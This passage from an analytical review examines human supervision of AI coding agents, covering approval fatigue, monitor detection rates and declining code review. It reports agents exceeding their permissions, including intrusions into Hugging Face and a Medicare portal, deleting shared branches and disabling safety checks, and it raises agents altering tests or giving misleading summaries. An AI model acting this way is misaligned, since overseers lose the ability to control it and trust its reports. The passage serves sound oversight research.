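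Dividing such a problem into smaller ones may help. When GPT-5-mini did this and left the parts it was unsure about to people, accuracy rose by 18 points on the exam questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts. These figures are imprecise because they come from at most about 30 of the AI's least confident answers in each set. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of whether an AI or a person was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but not whether the speaker was deceiving anyone.

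The smaller questions can also lead people in different wrong directions. One of Shi and colleagues' items asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its smaller questions and some of the answers to them. The three raters each started from a different person Gemini had suggested and ended with a different wrong director. To catch the problem, they would have had to check each suggested name and date, which was most of the original task.

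Some answers, like those to the long division problems in the calculator experiment, are much easier to check than to produce. A computer can run hundreds of tests on a program in seconds, even if the person who asked for the program could not have written it. But the tests have to cover the ways the program might fail. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. Students in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests.

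If training rewards a model for passing a particular set of tests, passing them becomes weaker evidence that its programs work in other cases. Thorough tests that were not used in training give a rater better evidence. Someone still has to write those tests and decide what the program should do, and that work is harder to keep up with when an AI agent produces more code than anyone has time to read.

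## Software developers supervising coding agents

A language model's answer has no effect until someone uses it, but a coding agent can delete files, send data to another computer or change a shared database before anyone has read its code. The developer who supervises it therefore has to judge its actions as well as its results, usually while trying to finish a piece of work.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the code and proposes a plan, which the developer approves. It then edits several files, writes a test for double charges, runs all the tests and fixes whatever fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally requested permission for every file change and command by default. When the agent finishes, the developer reads the changes and submits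 them as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A colleague may review it before someone merges it.

Approving a request takes a second, but checking it can take far longer. The last three rows of this table are based on real mistakes described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

| The agent asks to | The developer would have to check |
|---|---|
| Follow a plan | Whether it solves the right problem and leaves out nothing important, such as security |
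| Edit a file | What the new code does, and what else in the program relies on the old code |
| Run the tests | Whether they cover the ways the change could fail, and whether the agent has altered them |
| Delete old branches (separate versions of the code) | Whether these are the developer's own copies or shared ones |
| Cancel a job on a shared computer | Whether it is the right job or only has a similar name |
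| Repeat a failed release with a safety check turned off | Why the check failed |

A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete some on the shared server. The command fitted the request, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch such an error, a developer has to know which branches the command would delete and compare that with what they wanted.

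### How much work one result can contain

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at on 50% of attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

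A developer who doubts a 3.5-minute piece of work can redo it. Redoing 16 hours of work takes two working days, which defeats the purpose of using an agent, so the developer needs a faster way to check it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so a developer who gave it only tasks of that length would have to reject half the results.

METR's tests involve no interaction with people, and most everyday requests are much smaller than the test tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or the user interrupted it. But the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that produced three pull requests while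 working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., a session in which a person could have approved every step only by staying up all night.

Agents can also produce more code than a person can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, carefully reading 15,000 lines would take 30 hours.

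### Approval fatigue

When an agent makes dozens of requests, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These figures do not prove carelessness, since a perfect checker would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they seem to consider plans more carefully than individual commands.

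To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated monitor, an AI model that judges an agent's actions before they run. The published totals imply these combinations:

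| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the monitor caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the monitor alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, though the people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers might protect their own projects better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was making the monitor the default for many customers. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

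Anthropic does not report how often testers blocked harmless commands, so the testers may have failed to recognise the danger or been reluctant to block anything. The experiment also did not cover errors in the code itself. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review, more than worried about any other problem.

### Plans and passing tests as proof

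In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to find out how they check agents' work. The developers tried to prevent errors before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. Most of them rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

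When reviewing the result, many developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One read the plan and the final result but ignored the steps in between. Skipping those steps saves time only if the agent follows its plan, and other developers described agents that went off on tangents or forgot earlier decisions.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That condition is hard to meet. Experienced users quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) find agents useful for writing tests but complain that the tests are often poor. An agent that misunderstands why the online shop charges people twice could fix the wrong cause and write a test that checks only that fix. The test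 would pass, but the shop would still charge people twice.

Some participants skimmed the code or the agent's summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had read every line and the code "looked legit". As with the faulty calculator, careful attention could not fully replace knowledge. Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

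Not everyone took these shortcuts. One participant read and approved every line for serious projects, while others checked less when building prototypes, where errors mattered less. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews can show which checks people say they use, but not how many errors those checks miss. Developers who rely on tests might miss one error in 100 or half of them, depending on the tests and the kind of error.

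### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic found in records of Claude Code sessions that newer users let the agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily mean that someone has caught an error. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, it attributed 32% to users providing missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In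 other cases, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Users who approve actions automatically also have fewer chances to stop the agent by rejecting a request, so they would need to interrupt it more often even if they paid no more attention than before. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from those who leave after ten even in their first sessions. Most importantly, nobody knows how many errors the users should have caught, so missed errors could have risen faster than interruptions.

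### More code and less human review

A second developer can catch what the agent's user misses, provided that reviewers can keep up. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in merged pull requests. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored:

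| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the review percentages cover the same period, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

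The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly the same, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a steady merge rate is weaker evidence once the company has relaxed its reviews. Developers also revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so a security hole that goes unnoticed for a year doesn't add to that year's revert rate.

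He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes grew 2.6-fold per developer, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. AI may have helped developers clear old bugs or created new ones for them to fix, and the company's data can't show which. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-authored change. This is mildly reassuring, but errors that nobody had found would not appear in the data.

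Reviewers did not give AI's work less attention than comparable work by people. After allowing for size, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests from the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people, although they merged faster. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AI pull requests received human review less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

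Individual reviewers may become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

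Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved. The fall in comments also may not mean that reviewers became less careful, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. To distinguish growing trust from carelessness, researchers would have to give the same reviewers code with known errors at the start and again several months later.

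### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, agents produce more requests and information than people can follow, so people start to approve by habit. They also lose skill and familiarity with the work because they no longer do it themselves, so they miss more errors. If companies train agents on these careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which makes people even less careful.

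Approval by habit is the best-supported explanation. It fits both the testers' falling detection rate and the growing share of pull requests that received no comments, though neither finding comes from an experiment that varied only the number of requests.

The studies of colonoscopy and programming gave mixed evidence that people lose skill. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites another study by Balepur and colleagues (2026), in which agents helped people complete a programming task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. This could mean that they hadn't learned that particular program, rather than that they had lost a skill permanently, but either would make errors in the program harder to find.

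It is less certain that working with agents for months makes developers worse at finding errors. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said code they had not written was harder to understand, and one spent a long time trying to change a font size. But they did not say their ability to read code had declined. To test for a decline, researchers would have to track how many planted errors developers caught over time and compare them with a group that wrote its own code.

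The training loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It resembles the disputed experiments on training language models for human approval. It would also arise only if companies rewarded agents for developers' approvals without checking the work in another way. Rewarding code for passing thorough hidden tests would weaken the loop.

The slogan also doesn't distinguish between supervising an agent and letting it do the work. Most of the evidence on lost skill concerns people who handed over a task. Careful checking may have the opposite effect, as it seemed to in Shen and Tamkin's programming trial.

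Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The second point is stronger, because a developer who has learned where one agent makes mistakes may trust its successor in the wrong places.

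### Fewer and better-placed interventions

The opposing view is that approving every action was never a good way to supervise an agent. Anthropic argues that a person only needs to be able to step in when it matters. Developers seem to want this too. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 preferred to check in at important milestones, and two more preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

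Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its platform for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked permission only for such actions, 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests, and a developer could spend several minutes on each. Real dangers would also make up a larger share of the requests, which should make them easier to notice.

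The estimate comes from Claude's own classification of the actions, and some of them may have been simulated. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody reverses it. An incorrect price calculation is easy to fix in the code, but the shop may have overcharged thousands of customers before anyone notices.

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They too recommend saving requests for decisions that need human judgement, and showing related changes together. But they doubt that better software alone will be enough, so they also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them practise without AI. The disagreement is about why supervision fails. Fewer requests should solve most of the problem if people are mainly tired of requests, but people who no longer understand the code may study eight requests carefully and still approve the wrong one.

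### How long two incidents went unnoticed

Developers who step in only when it matters also need to find out in time that something has gone wrong. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take, even at a company that develops agents. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme, on 18 June, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, at least six weeks later.

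These delays do not show how quickly a developer notices an error in an ordinary session. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during an evaluation of the agents, and two cases cannot establish a typical delay. Incidents that nobody has discovered are also left out, so the full range probably includes longer delays than the known ones.

### Remedies for agent supervision

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated monitor the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The monitor allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then usually tries a safer approach. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the developer has to approve actions manually again.

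Besides the experiment with planted commands, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the monitor on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The monitor missed about nine of them (17%). It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a monitor with these error rates would catch about eight of them and raise about 40 false alarms. About five in six blocks would then be false alarms, and if every block went to the developer, approval fatigue could return on a smaller scale.

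In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A short question to the developer about the intended result could help, because the developer knows what they meant and the monitor is weakest at identifying what the user has agreed to. But the monitor can prompt a question only about actions it flags as doubtful, just as an automated car can request help only when it detects that help is needed.

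Results from ordinary use are harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and the monitor, so the tasks may have differed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes themselves when those changes affect systems that customers use.

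Errors noticed late do less harm if developers can undo them. Developers already keep earlier versions of their code, so they can review and reverse an agent's edits after it finishes. An agent could also save a copy before it deletes anything. The case for undo is mostly logical, since a developer who can restore a file has less need to predict every consequence of changing it. But undo cannot make a published password secret again, and it does not help anyone notice the error.

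Summaries may save reading time, but the developer has to rely on the agent's description of its own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against the log of what the agent did. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues suggested that showing the evidence may also help more than showing a verdict. A summary could do this by listing changed files, failed tests and skipped checks, though developers reviewing code might respond differently from the participants in that experiment.

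Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors. Rotation may keep people alert, but it gives each reviewer less time to learn a particular program. Planting errors would at least test whether rotation or rechecking works. Anthropic's experiment showed how to plant a dangerous command safely, by changing only the text of the request. Errors in the code itself are riskier to plant because a missed one could reach customers.
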